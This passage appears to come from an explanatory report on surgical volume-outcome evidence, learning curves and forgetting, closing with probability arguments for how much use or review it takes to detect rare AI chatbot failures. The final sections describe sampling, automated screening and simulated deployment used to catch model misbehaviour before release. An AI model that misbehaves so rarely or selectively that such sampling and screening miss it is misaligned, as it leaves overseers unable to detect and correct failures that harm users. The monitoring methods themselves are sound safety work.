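### When Swedish cancer clinics closed

The closest thing to the coin toss comes from Sweden, where regional councils run nearly all the hospitals and usually assign patients to the nearest one. A law of 2000 stopped the councils from running budget deficits. Many discussed concentrating hospital services to save money, and local political negotiations determined which ones did.

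Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström (2014), in *Learning-by-doing in a highly skilled profession when stakes are high*, used the resulting closures of cancer surgery clinics to study 109,761 operations for breast, bowel and prostate cancer between 1998 and 2007. They found seven closures and two reopenings, and measured whether each patient was still alive four years after surgery.

Their simplest estimate follows the same steps as the invented example. A closure raised the number of cancer operations at the remaining hospitals in the region by about 18%, or 0.167 on the logarithmic scale that they used. It raised four-year survival by 1.2 percentage points. Dividing 0.012 by 0.167 gives an effect of about 0.07 for each unit of log volume. This estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The researchers then allowed each region's closures to have a different effect on volume, since some regions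 closed larger clinics than others. With further adjustments, this gave their preferred estimate of 0.048, which was statistically significant:

change in survival = 0.048 × ln(new volume ÷ old volume)

If a hospital doubles its volume, survival rises by 0.048 × ln 2, or about 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1 point to nearly 6. The working paper reports a gain of 4.8 points for a doubling, which is actually the gain from multiplying volume by about 2.7. For a hospital that goes from 70 operations a year to 130, the correct figure is about 3.0 points, not the published 4.1.

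The working paper also gives two four-year death rates, 39% in one table and an implied 22% in the main results. The 39% probably includes deaths after four years, because that rate falls steadily from 58% for patients treated in 1998 to 21% for those treated in 2007, who were tracked for the shortest time before the records ended in 2011. If the rate is 22%, doubling a hospital's volume would prevent about one death in seven over four years.

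A plain comparison of hospitals, without any instrument, had given a similar estimate of 0.057, so reputation and patient mix seem to have exaggerated the benefit only slightly. They may also have had large effects that cancelled out.

Avdic and colleagues checked many other ways in which a closure might have improved survival:

- **Different patients.** The surviving hospitals took in people from the closed clinics' areas, who might have been healthier. The researchers left out everyone from those areas and looked only at the hospitals' original patients. The estimate fell slightly, from 0.055 to 0.048.
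- **Better surgeons.** Of the surgeons at hospitals that closed their cancer clinics, 18% moved to another hospital in the region. They made up only 2.4% of the surgeons at the remaining hospitals and earned less on average than their new colleagues, which suggests that they were not unusually skilled.
- **Better hospitals.** If the remaining hospitals had improved in general, their heart patients should have benefited too. The closures had no significant effect on either the number of heart operations or survival after them.
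- **Different methods.** Surgeons did not become significantly more likely to use less invasive operations or surgical robots. Adjusting for patients' distance from hospital made almost no difference either.

The check on surgeons could have missed an important change in who operated on cancer, because the employment records covered whole hospitals and the researchers counted specialists in related fields, such as anaesthesia, as surgeons. A few newcomers could make up much of a cancer surgery team while barely changing the hospital-wide figures. The heart patients' results would not show a change confined to cancer care. For example, a region that reorganised its cancer surgery might have improved diagnosis or follow-up at the same time.

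Hentschker and Mennicken objected that hospitals may close because their quality is poor. Leaving out the closed clinics' patients largely answers this, because a bad clinic's results no longer enter the calculation. A more serious weakness is that the study has only nine closures and reopenings, despite having more than 100,000 patients. If something else improved cancer care in two or three of the affected regions, it could account for much of the result.

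Even so, this is better evidence for a real effect of volume than any comparison of busy and quiet hospitals. Patients were also less likely to need another cancer operation within three years when volume rose, as we would expect if surgeons were removing tumours more completely.

The benefit seemed to stop at about 140 cancer operations a year. The typical hospital did 130, so many could still have improved by doing more. The figure of 140 has weaker support than the overall benefit because it comes from comparing each hospital with itself over time. There were too few closures to estimate separate effects for small and large hospitals.

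They used the same weaker method to compare hospitals with high and low surgeon turnover. Survival rose steeply with volume where turnover was low, but not at all where it was high. This suggests that most of the learning stayed with individual surgeons, and that hospitals lost it when those surgeons left. It could also mean that badly run hospitals both lose their staff and fail to learn.

*Estimating returns to hospital volume* (Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström, 2019), a revised version of the 2014 paper, still reports "substantial positive effects" on survival, though its abstract gives no figure to compare with the 2014 estimate. The researchers are more cautious about the cause. In 2014 they called the changes in volume "exogenous", meaning unrelated to the hospitals' quality, and in 2019 they called them "arguably exogenous". They also removed learning-by-doing from the title and described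 it as "an important explanation". According to SNS's *The volume-outcome relationship in healthcare* (2019), a summary for policymakers, the closures led surgeons to do 25% more operations a year on average. That fits the earlier finding that volume rose while the number of surgeons did not.

### Better hands or better decisions

Practice could make surgeons better at operating or at deciding when to operate. Huguet, Joutard and colleagues (2022), in *What underlies the observed hospital volume-outcome relationship?*, tried to separate these effects for ovarian cancer. They studied 355 women who began treatment in three French regions in 2012. The women went to 74 hospitals, 20 of which treated only one such patient that year.

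Doctors can operate on ovarian cancer straight away or give chemotherapy first to shrink the tumour. The researchers measured success by whether the surgeon removed all visible cancer. They used distance and population density as instruments and, with their simple model, found no causal effect of volume.

They then built a fuller model that included the choice of treatment. Busier hospitals gave chemotherapy first more often. Among women who had surgery first, those at busier hospitals were more likely to have the whole tumour removed. Volume made almost no difference for women who had chemotherapy first, probably because the operation was easier. The simple model didn't show the benefit because it combined the two groups.

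Huguet and colleagues used the fuller model to predict what would happen if busy hospitals took over the decisions, or both the decisions and the surgery:

| Arrangement | Advanced cancers given chemotherapy first | Tumour completely removed, all patients | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital decides and operates | 36.5% | 56.1% | 39 km |
| A busy hospital decides, the usual hospital operates | 56.3% | 64.4% | 39 km |
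| A busy hospital decides and operates | 56.3% | 71.6% | 66 km |

Moving all the patients would raise the rate of complete removal by 15.5 percentage points. Sharing only the decisions would raise it by 8.3 points, and nobody would have to travel further. If this is right, a hospital can get much of the benefit of experience by taking advice from someone who has it.

The predictions are fragile because the sample is small and the benefit appeared only after the researchers added several assumptions about how treatment, volume and unmeasured illness are related. Complete removal is also only a proxy for survival, since chemotherapy that makes a tumour easier to remove doesn't necessarily help the patient live longer. The study is more convincing as evidence that good judgement may be part of what busy hospitals learn than as an estimate of how large that part is.

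### Learning and scale

A good instrument can show that volume improves outcomes, but not how. When a clinic closes, a nearby hospital gets more practice, but also more income and more reason to buy equipment. Hentschker and Mennicken use "practice makes perfect" to cover both learning and economies of scale.

A hospital that performs more heart surgery can afford better facilities, even if its surgeons don't improve with practice, because it spreads the fixed costs over more patients. Huckman (2005), in *Hospital Integration and Vertical Consolidation*, reports that hospitals applying to start heart surgery programmes in New York between 1996 and 2000 expected to spend an average of $14 million each, not counting specialist nurses and technicians. Over ten years, that is $14,000 a patient for a hospital with 100 patients a year and $1,400 for one with 1,000.

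Busy hospitals also tend to be larger and are more often teaching hospitals. In the French ovarian cancer study, the ten busiest hospitals had an average of 61 surgeons, compared with 21 at the others, and seven of the ten were teaching hospitals, compared with 5% of the others. A patient who moves to one of the ten therefore gets a larger surgical staff and usually a teaching hospital, as well as a more practised surgeon.

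The Swedish evidence favours learning. The remaining hospitals did not hire significantly more surgeons or use robots more often, and the benefit of volume depended on keeping the same staff. A pure scale effect should persist in hospitals with high turnover, because equipment stays when a surgeon leaves. But surgeons used robots in only about 5% of the prostate operations and in none of the others, so robot use was a poor test of whether scale mattered. The hospitals may also have improved in ways the researchers did not measure, such as adding specialist nurses or better scanning.

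Timing offers another test, because scale depends on how many patients a hospital treats now, while learning depends on how many it has treated over time. Avdic and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. As they counted more past years, the estimated effect of past experience grew and that of the current year shrank, which fits lasting learning. But none of the estimates for past experience was statistically significant when the model also included current volume.

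The distinction matters for policy because a hospital can buy equipment before its first patient arrives, but it can get practice only by treating patients or hiring a surgeon who gained it elsewhere. If practice is what counts, moving patients from one team to another may improve care at the busier hospital and worsen it at the one that lost them. Huckman found that when New York hospitals bought others in the 1990s, the buyers gained heart patients from competitors, with little effect on the average quality of care.

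### What minimum-volume rules achieved

Germany set minimum volumes for five procedures in 2004, and hospitals below the minimum may no longer perform the procedure. Hentschker and Mennicken criticized the government for relying on international studies that showed an association between volume and quality but had not established the cause. France and the Netherlands have also introduced minimum volumes for some operations.

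There is little evidence that such rules have saved lives. *Management of complications of the upper gastrointestinal tract following external primary procedures*, a German case series, cites a 2017 study that found significantly fewer deaths after surgery on the oesophagus at hospitals that met the legal minimum number of operations. This again compares busy hospitals with quiet ones, and it would give the same result even if the rule had never changed where patients went.

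A proper evaluation of a rule that moves surgery to high-volume hospitals would compare all of a country's patients before and after the rule, including those who had to travel further and those who gave up on treatment. It would also need a similar group that the rule did not affect, because surgery was improving anyway. Marcin and colleagues described the studies of policies to concentrate bypass surgery as inconclusive. *Influence of trends in hospital volume over time on patient outcomes* similarly reports that countries have had "varying results" when they tried to move procedures to high-volume hospitals.

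Concentrating care can fail even if practice helps. Avdic and colleagues contrasted their results with those of hospital mergers in England, which did not improve quality. They suggested that merging whole hospitals adds patients in every department, including those where more practice brings no benefit. A rule that concentrates one difficult operation is more likely to work, but it still helps only if patients go to hospitals below the plateau or to hospitals that were already better. Barker and colleagues warned that if selective referral explains the pattern, a government that expands the wrong hospitals could make results worse.

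A hospital can treat enough cases in a broad category to satisfy a regulator's volume rule and still have almost no practice at one of the hardest operations within it. France requires hospitals to meet volume conditions before they can perform certain kinds of cancer surgery. All 74 hospitals in the ovarian cancer study were authorised to treat gynaecological cancers, yet 54 treated five or fewer ovarian cancer patients in the year.

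## Learning curves, plateaus and forgetting

Annual volume is a poor measure of experience, so some researchers have numbered each surgeon's operations from the first and compared early patients with later ones. This also makes it less of a problem that good surgeons attract more patients through their reputation, because a surgeon who was always good should have had good results from the start.

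### The shape of the curve

The standard learning curve is

rate = *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *n* is cumulative volume, *a* is the rate of some bad outcome at the first case, and *b* determines how fast that rate falls. Doubling *n* multiplies the rate by 2 to the power −*b*. If *b* is 0.32, that comes to 0.80, so every doubling of experience makes the bad outcome about 20% less common. A surgeon gets the same proportional improvement from going from 10 cases to 20 as from going from 1,000 to 2,000.

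The improvement is therefore quick at first and slow later. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year needs one year to go from 100 to 200, two more to reach 400 and another four to reach 800. A plot of the results by year will go nearly flat, although the surgeon still learns as much from each doubling as before.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that enough practice will bring the rate as close to zero as anyone likes. But some patients will die or relapse whoever operates on them, so a realistic curve needs a floor, *c*:

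rate = *c* + *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *a* is the avoidable part of the rate at the first case, which is the only part that practice reduces. The table compares two hypothetical surgeons, one with no floor and one with a floor of 4%. Both start with a complication rate of 10% and have *b* = 0.32.

| Cumulative volume | Rate with no floor | Rate with a 4% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 6.9% |
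| 100 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.3% |

These two surgeons look the same over their first ten cases, with perhaps one complication each, but after a thousand cases one has four times the complication rate of the other. A forecaster who fits the simple formula to early cases and extrapolates will often predict improvements that don't happen.

A *plateau* is the range of volume over which more cases bring no measurable improvement. The surgeon whose rate has a floor still improves slightly between 1,000 and 10,000 cases, from 4.7% to 4.3%, but detecting that change would take thousands of patients.

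### Where prostate surgeons stopped improving

The best-known curve of this kind comes from Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007), in *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy*. They studied 7,765 men whose prostates were removed by 72 surgeons at four American academic hospitals between 1987 and 2003. For each man, they counted how many prostate removals the surgeon had already done. They also looked for a later rise in the man's blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate, which suggests that the cancer has returned.

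After adjustment for the severity of the cancer, the predicted chance of recurrence within five years was 17.9% for patients whose surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% for those whose surgeon had done 250. The uncertainty range for the difference was 4.6 to 10.1 percentage points. The curve began to flatten only at about 250 operations, which many surgeons would take years to reach.

More than one in six prostate cancer patients of an inexperienced surgeon would have a recurrence, and one in 14 would have a recurrence that a more experienced surgeon would have prevented. *Outcome of Prostate Cancer Surgery Depends on the Experience of the Surgeon*, an announcement from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre where several of the researchers worked, mistakenly gave one in 14 as the overall recurrence rate for these patients.

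A simple learning curve drawn through the two published figures has *b* = 0.16, which means that recurrence falls by about 10% each time the number of operations doubles. Extended to 1,500 operations, the curve predicts a recurrence rate of 8%, but the observed curve had levelled off long before that. In a later analysis, the researchers looked separately at men whose cancer was still confined to the prostate. For them, recurrence approached zero when the surgeon had done 1,500 operations or more. The plateau for all the men together seems to have come from cancers that had already spread, which no surgeon could have removed completely.

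The floor therefore depends on case mix, and a flat overall rate can hide continued improvement on preventable failures. Similarly, when an AI developer's harm rate stops falling, the developer may have nothing left to learn, or the remaining harms may be ones that changes to the model can't prevent, and the overall rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Selection could also produce a curve like this without any learning. If weak surgeons attract few patients and give up the operation after thirty cases, they contribute only to the left end of the curve, so results will seem to improve with experience even if no individual surgeon improves. Vickers and Cronin (2010), in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve*, describe checking for this by repeating the analysis with only surgeons who did at least 100 operations. The 2007 paper reported that its result was robust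 to such checks.

Vickers and Cronin also summarised two findings that make experience look less powerful. First, surgeons with similar numbers of past operations had different recurrence rates. Second, surgeons who had not done a fellowship, a period of advanced specialist training, began with about the same recurrence rates as those who had, but their rates did not improve with experience. Fellowships may teach surgeons how to learn from their own cases, or the people who win fellowships may already be better at it.

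### Starting again with a new technique

In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon operates through small cuts with long instruments while watching a screen. *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009) analysed 4,702 men whose prostates were removed this way by 29 surgeons in Europe and North America. One of the surgeons had invented the procedure, so the data include its first patient.

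The risk of recurrence within five years was 17% when the surgeon had done 10 of these operations, 16% after 250 and 9% after 750. Surgeons apparently learned the laparoscopic operation more slowly than the open one. The researchers warned against concluding that surgeons don't improve in their first 250 cases, since the margins of error are wide enough to allow faster early learning. Only five of the surgeons did 250 or more, but their curve had a similar shape when analysed alone. This is good evidence that the improvement came from surgeons getting better with experience rather than from weaker surgeons dropping out.

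The possibility that everyone's methods improved over the same years is harder to rule out. When the researchers added the year of treatment to their model, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they also adjusted for whether the surgeon had previously done open prostate surgery. They had good reasons for both adjustments, but because the result's significance depends on which ones are included, it is less secure than the headline figures suggest.

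Surgeons who had previously done open surgery did surprisingly worse at the laparoscopic operation. For a typical patient whose surgeon had done 100 laparoscopic operations, the risk of recurrence was 7.8% if the surgeon had never done the open operation and 20.1% if they had. The researchers suggested that the anatomy looks subtly different through a laparoscope and that experienced surgeons interpret it using a mental picture from open surgery. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*, a systematic review, cites a similar result for complications, with a learning curve of 700 cases for surgeons experienced in the open operation and 250 for those with little open experience.

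The surgeons' experience matters for OpenAI's argument that lessons from one model carry forward to the next, because it shows that practice at one task doesn't guarantee a benefit at another, even a closely similar one. Removing a prostate through small cuts has the same purpose as removing it through a large one, and the patients have the same disease, so one would expect practice at the old operation to help with the new one, or at worst to make no difference.

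The length of a learning curve also depends on what one measures. The same review cites a surgeon whose operating times levelled off after about 80 laparoscopic cases, far fewer than the number over which cancer control kept improving. Nine Australian surgeons gave blood transfusions to 2.4% of patients in their first 100 cases and 0.8% in their second 100, but their rate of positive margins (cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue) barely changed, from 18.4% to 17.5%. By contrast, *Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy* (Mitre, Chammas and colleagues, 2013) reports that one low-volume surgeon's positive margin rate fell from 29.1% in the first 55 patients to 21.8% in the next 55 and 5.5% in the last 55.

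In 2009, Vickers and his colleagues asked whether surgical robots, which give the surgeon finer control of the instruments, would shorten the learning curve. *The impact of experience on the risk of surgical margins* applied the same method to 1,827 men who had robotic operations. More experienced surgeons left fewer positive margins, after adjustment for the stage and grade of the cancer, so practice still matters in robotic surgery. However, Vickers and Cronin had found that a surgeon's rate of positive margins agrees poorly with the rate of recurrence among that surgeon's patients, so fewer positive margins are only weak evidence that fewer cancers will return.

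### How long experience lasts

The learning-curve formula gives an operation from ten years ago the same weight as one from last week, but people forget and teams break up. *Forgetting* here means any loss over time of the benefit of past experience, whether or not an individual's memory causes it.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated it in the same paper that used geography to separate practice from reputation. They had hospital records from Florida and California for three operations: bypass, repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm, and the Whipple procedure, which removes part of the pancreas and parts of neighbouring organs, usually because of cancer. They defined a hospital's experience as

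experience this quarter = operations this quarter + λ × experience last quarter

λ measures how much a hospital retains from past operations, from 0 (last quarter's operations are of no use now) to 1 (the hospital forgets nothing). The estimates were 0.93 for the Whipple procedure, 0.51 for aneurysm repair and about zero for bypass.

If a hospital performs a steady *q* operations a quarter, its experience levels off at *q* ÷ (1 − λ), where the amount forgotten each quarter equals the amount added. The table shows what this implies.

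| Operation | Experience retained after one quarter | Retained after a year | Most experience a hospital can accumulate at steady volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipple procedure | 93% | 75% | 14 quarters' operations |
| Aneurysm repair | 51% | 7% | 2 quarters' operations |
| Coronary bypass | about 0% | about 0% | 1 quarter's operations |

A hospital that does two Whipple procedures a quarter will thus never have more than about 29 operations' worth of useful experience, even after thirty years. Forgetting causes this plateau, so doing more cases per quarter would raise it. More cases would not help with the prostate surgeons' plateau, which is caused by cancers that have already spread.

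The researchers also estimated what would happen if a hospital doubled its volume for one quarter and then went back to normal. For the Whipple procedure, the death rate would fall by about 3% of its usual level and would still be noticeably lower six quarters later. For aneurysm repair, it would fall by 6%, but almost all the benefit would be gone by the third quarter.

Heart surgeons probably don't forget how to do a bypass in three months. Gowrisankaran and his colleagues suggested that deaths after bypass depend more on care before and after the operation, by teams whose nurses and other staff keep changing. A pancreatic surgeon's skill, on the other hand, stays with the surgeon. This explanation fits the Swedish cancer clinics, where volume helped only if surgeon turnover was low.

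But we would also see zero retention if bypass volume worked entirely through scale, which depends only on current patients. The researchers argued against this, saying that surgeons don't change jobs nearly fast enough to explain such rapid forgetting. Their argument covers surgeons, but not nurses or equipment.

The estimates also depend on the assumption that volume is unrelated to hospitals' unmeasured quality. When the researchers relaxed that assumption, the results made no sense. When they used annual instead of quarterly data, they found that hospitals retained almost no experience in any of the three operations, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate that a hospital keeps 75% of its Whipple experience for a year. The ranking of the three operations is more believable than the estimates themselves.

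Knowledge retention varies just as much across other industries. Gowrisankaran and his colleagues cite estimates that aircraft producers retained 85% of their knowledge from one quarter to the next, builders of Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War retained 42%, and pizza franchises retained 7%.

A surgeon's results can depend on how often they operate as well as how many operations they have done. In *Surgical learning curve*, Bishara (2013) summarised a study of a less invasive way to repair heart valves. Surgeons needed 75 to 125 operations to master the technique, and then had to do more than one a week to maintain their results.

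For some operations, researchers have found very little learning by individual surgeons. One group used the records of 19,978 bypass patients to follow 57 heart surgeons in Florida who had completed their residencies after 1997, comparing each surgeon's own results over time. Neither the surgeon's current volume nor cumulative volume had a significant effect on deaths, and the effects on complications were inconsistent. The experience that did seem to matter lost almost all its effect from one quarter to the next.

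These surgeons averaged 350 patients each. With a death rate of about 3%, that is only about ten deaths per surgeon, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement. The surgeons may also have had little left to learn about a routine operation. They had finished years of training, and may have gone through the steep part of the learning curve with a more senior surgeon present.

### Why equal volume gives unequal learning

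In the late 1990s, heart surgery departments began to adopt a new, less invasive procedure that changed the jobs of everyone in the operating theatre. Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001), in *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, used the operating times of 660 patients to compare how quickly 16 hospitals learned it. All the teams had taken the same three-day course. Operations generally became quicker with practice, but some hospitals improved much faster than others.

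INFORMS's *Teamwork characterizes surgical teams that are faster learners of new procedures* (2001), an account by the society that published the study, compares two of the hospitals. One of the worst learners was a large, nationally famous academic centre. One of the fastest was a community hospital that was slower than average for its first seven cases. By its fiftieth case, it could do a comparable operation in an estimated 132 minutes, while the average hospital took 220.

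At the community hospital, the surgeon chose people who had worked well together, and the trained team stayed the same for the first 15 operations. At the academic centre, people joined the team largely because they were available, and they did not meet to discuss cases beforehand. The surgeon there said, "I try to do something new on every case."

These details are persuasive, but with 16 hospitals and so many differences between them, nobody can be sure which practices mattered. Operating time also doesn't measure harm, although a shorter operation is usually better for the patient. The study does establish that hospitals with the same training and number of cases can learn at very different rates. Similarly, *Volume creates value* (Svarts, Thorell and Engwall, 2022) found that higher annual volume in Swedish obesity surgery greatly shortened operations at some hospitals and made almost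 no difference at others.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital, which let them separate the effect of the surgeon from that of the team. Fewer of a surgeon's patients died at a hospital when the surgeon had recently operated more there, but extra operations elsewhere brought no significant improvement. Unless surgeons take their easier patients to the hospital where they are busiest, some of what they learn must be about particular colleagues, equipment and routines.

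Experience with particular colleagues seems to matter. *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance* (Chen, 2021) used Medicare records for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the doctors caring for the patient in hospital. A one-standard-deviation increase in that shared experience, roughly the difference between a typical pairing and a clearly familiar one, reduced deaths within 30 days by 10% to 14%.

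*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* (KC and Staats, 2012) followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 beating-heart bypass operations over the ten years after the technique appeared. Practice at the new operation improved results more than practice at conventional bypass did. Surgeons with more experience from other hospitals learned more slowly at their current one.

KC, Staats and Gino, in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, found that surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures (patient deaths), but learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. They explained this with attribution theory, which describes how people assign causes to events. A surgeon whose patient dies is inclined to blame the patient's condition, and so doesn't look for a mistake. When a colleague's patient dies, the surgeon suspects the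 colleague and tries to work out what went wrong. Surgeons learned more from their own failures as they accumulated successes and as they saw more failures by colleagues.

The explanation is plausible, but the pattern is hard to interpret. Deaths are rare, so a surgeon's count of successes is almost the same as a count of all operations. A surgeon with many past deaths may be less skilled or take sicker patients, and either could lead to poor results later even if the surgeon had learned from those deaths.

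Gino, a co-author of this paper, also co-authored four retracted papers. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), who write the blog Data Colada, presented evidence of data tampering in those four, and Gino sued them. Their evidence did not concern this paper. KC and Staats had already reported on 71 surgeons and more than 6,500 operations in their earlier paper, which Gino did not co-write, so the surgical data probably did not originate with her.

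Failures can also do harm without teaching anything, at least in the short run. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, found that recent failures worsened heart surgeons' later performance, and that working in a familiar team reduced this effect.

AI developers describe their experience by the number of users and conversations they have had, which is like describing a surgeon's experience by the number of operations performed. Judging by the evidence on surgeons, it would be more informative to know whether the people who investigated last year's failures still work at the company, and whether they hear about failures at other companies.

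### Who pays for the early cases

Later patients benefit from a surgeon's experience, while earlier ones face a higher risk. The 2007 prostate figures give a rough estimate of the harm. If the risk of recurrence falls from 17.9% to 10.7% along a simple learning curve between a surgeon's tenth and 250th operations, about four more of those 240 men will have a recurrence than if a surgeon with 250 operations had treated them all. If the risk falls in a straight line, about nine more will. The other men are no worse off, but none of the 240 can know in advance which group he will be in.

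The trade-off is even worse when there are no later patients to benefit from a surgeon's experience. In the laparoscopic study, 12 of the 29 surgeons each did fewer than 50 of the operations. Unless they continued after the study ended, their patients bore the risks of being treated by a beginner without helping to train an expert.

Vickers and colleagues pointed out that the only way to have fewer surgeons at the start of the learning curve is to let fewer surgeons do the operation. This argument for concentrating surgery holds even if busy hospitals are no better in any other way. Concentration reduces the number of beginners but can't eliminate them, because surgeons retire and have to be replaced.

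Supervision can protect patients while a beginner learns. *A safe teaching protocol of LRP (Laparoscopic Radical Prostatectomy)* reports on ten trainee surgeons who each did their first 25 laparoscopic prostate operations under a tutor. The trainees' operations took 241 minutes on average, compared with 150 for the tutor's, and the trainees' patients lost somewhat more blood, 350 millilitres compared with 250. The tutor also kept more of the difficult cases, and 30% of the tutor's patients had high-risk cancer, compared with 20% of the trainees'. Giving beginners easier patients is sensible, but it makes their results look better than they would with the same mix of patients as the tutor.

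After the trainees became independent, they could do the operation acceptably but were not yet any faster than before, taking 249 minutes on average. Only 10% of their patients were high-risk by then, so they or other doctors were probably still choosing their cases carefully.

Simulation goes further, because it lets trainees make their first mistakes without a patient. Vickers and his colleagues recommended more practical training in laboratories and operating theatres, and asked whether programmes that include simulated surgery should be more widely available. They also wanted research into which parts of an expert's technique change with experience, so that teachers could pass these on to beginners directly. But simulated practice helps only if the skill carries over to real operations. The laparoscopic surgeons who came from open surgery had already operated on patients' prostates, and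 they still did worse than laparoscopic surgeons without that experience.

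## What probability theory says more use can reveal

Surgeons can learn from a mistake only after somebody has made it, and many of the failures AI developers hope to learn from are far rarer than surgical complications. Simple probability shows how much use it takes before a rare failure is likely to appear.

Suppose a fault makes a chatbot fail with probability *p* in each use, independently of every other use. The chance that the fault stays hidden for *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that gave a small hospital's chance of a year without deaths. So

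chance of at least one failure in *n* uses = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Uses | Fault of 1 in 1,000 | Fault of 1 in 100,000 | Fault of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | about 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | about 100% | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 10 million | about 100% | about 100% | 63% |
| 100 million | about 100% | about 100% | over 99.99% |

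*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and does harm in one query in a million. It will do harm once a day on average, but more than once on some days and not at all on about 37% of days.

After 10,000 uses, a developer has almost certainly seen a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 uses, and further use only shows it again. The next tenfold increase in use mostly reveals faults that occur in around 1 in 100,000. If a system has ten faults at each level of rarity, repairing the ten 1-in-1,000 faults prevents one failure in every 100 uses. Finding the ten 1-in-10,000 faults takes ten times as much use, and repairing them prevents one failure in every 1,000 uses. Each step still removes about nine-tenths of the remaining failure rate, so the developer can keep reporting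 large percentage improvements while preventing fewer and fewer failures per use. The rare faults are worth this effort mainly if they are more harmful than the common ones.

Faults in real software seem to be distributed roughly this way. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied tools that feed a program automatically generated inputs until it crashes. Across almost 300 programs, doubling the number of inputs per minute halved the time needed to find the same bugs again, but finding each additional new bug required multiplying the number of inputs.

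### What a clean record proves

A developer may also want to know what it can conclude when nothing has gone wrong. Take the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Any failure rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

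Adding up the bounds for several kinds of harm gives too high a bound on the total risk. If a developer checks a million conversations for 20 kinds of harm and finds none, the bound for each kind is three in a million. These add up to 60 in a million, but the bound on all 20 together is still three in a million, because the developer has seen no harm of any kind. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the bound's pessimism compounds in this way when people combine probabilities.

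The best-known application is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

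At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers. The record could show more about injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a few million miles without failures would be enough to show that injury and crash rates were no higher than those of human drivers.

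The 275-million-mile test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a death. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance. A developer whose cars kill people can still estimate the death rate, but measuring a rate close to the human one to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles of driving.

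Evidence from outside road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) assumed that an assessor begins with some confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts 90% confident of this needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. The lower figure is justified only if there is good evidence for the initial 90%, such as a simple emergency braking system that engineers can verify separately.

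### Uses served and uses examined

So far, *n* has been the number of uses in which somebody would notice a failure. A developer that serves a billion conversations and examines 100,000 can learn directly from only 100,000, apart from whatever users report. If reviewers examine *m* conversations and recognise a failure with probability *d* when they see one, then

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ᵐ

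The number of conversations served does not appear in this formula. Suppose one company has a billion conversations a month, another has 10 million, and each examines a random 100,000. If both chatbots have a fault that appears in 1 in 1,000 conversations and the reviewers are reliable, each company will find about 100 examples and can estimate the failure rate to within about 20%, so the larger company gains no advantage from having 100 times the volume.

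If a fault occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, each company's sample has only a 1% chance of containing an example. Volume starts to matter if both companies screen every conversation automatically, because the larger company will then have about 100 examples a month to find and the smaller company about 1. But if the screening program wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, the larger company will also get 100,000 false alarms a month. To benefit from its volume, it needs either a very accurate program or many reviewers.

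A random sample also reflects the conversations that a model is likely to have after release, which is why OpenAI's staff have used one to forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described replaying past conversations using that model. They wrote that this reduces the problem of coverage to taking a large enough sample and recognising misbehaviour in it. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 responses, and acknowledged that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

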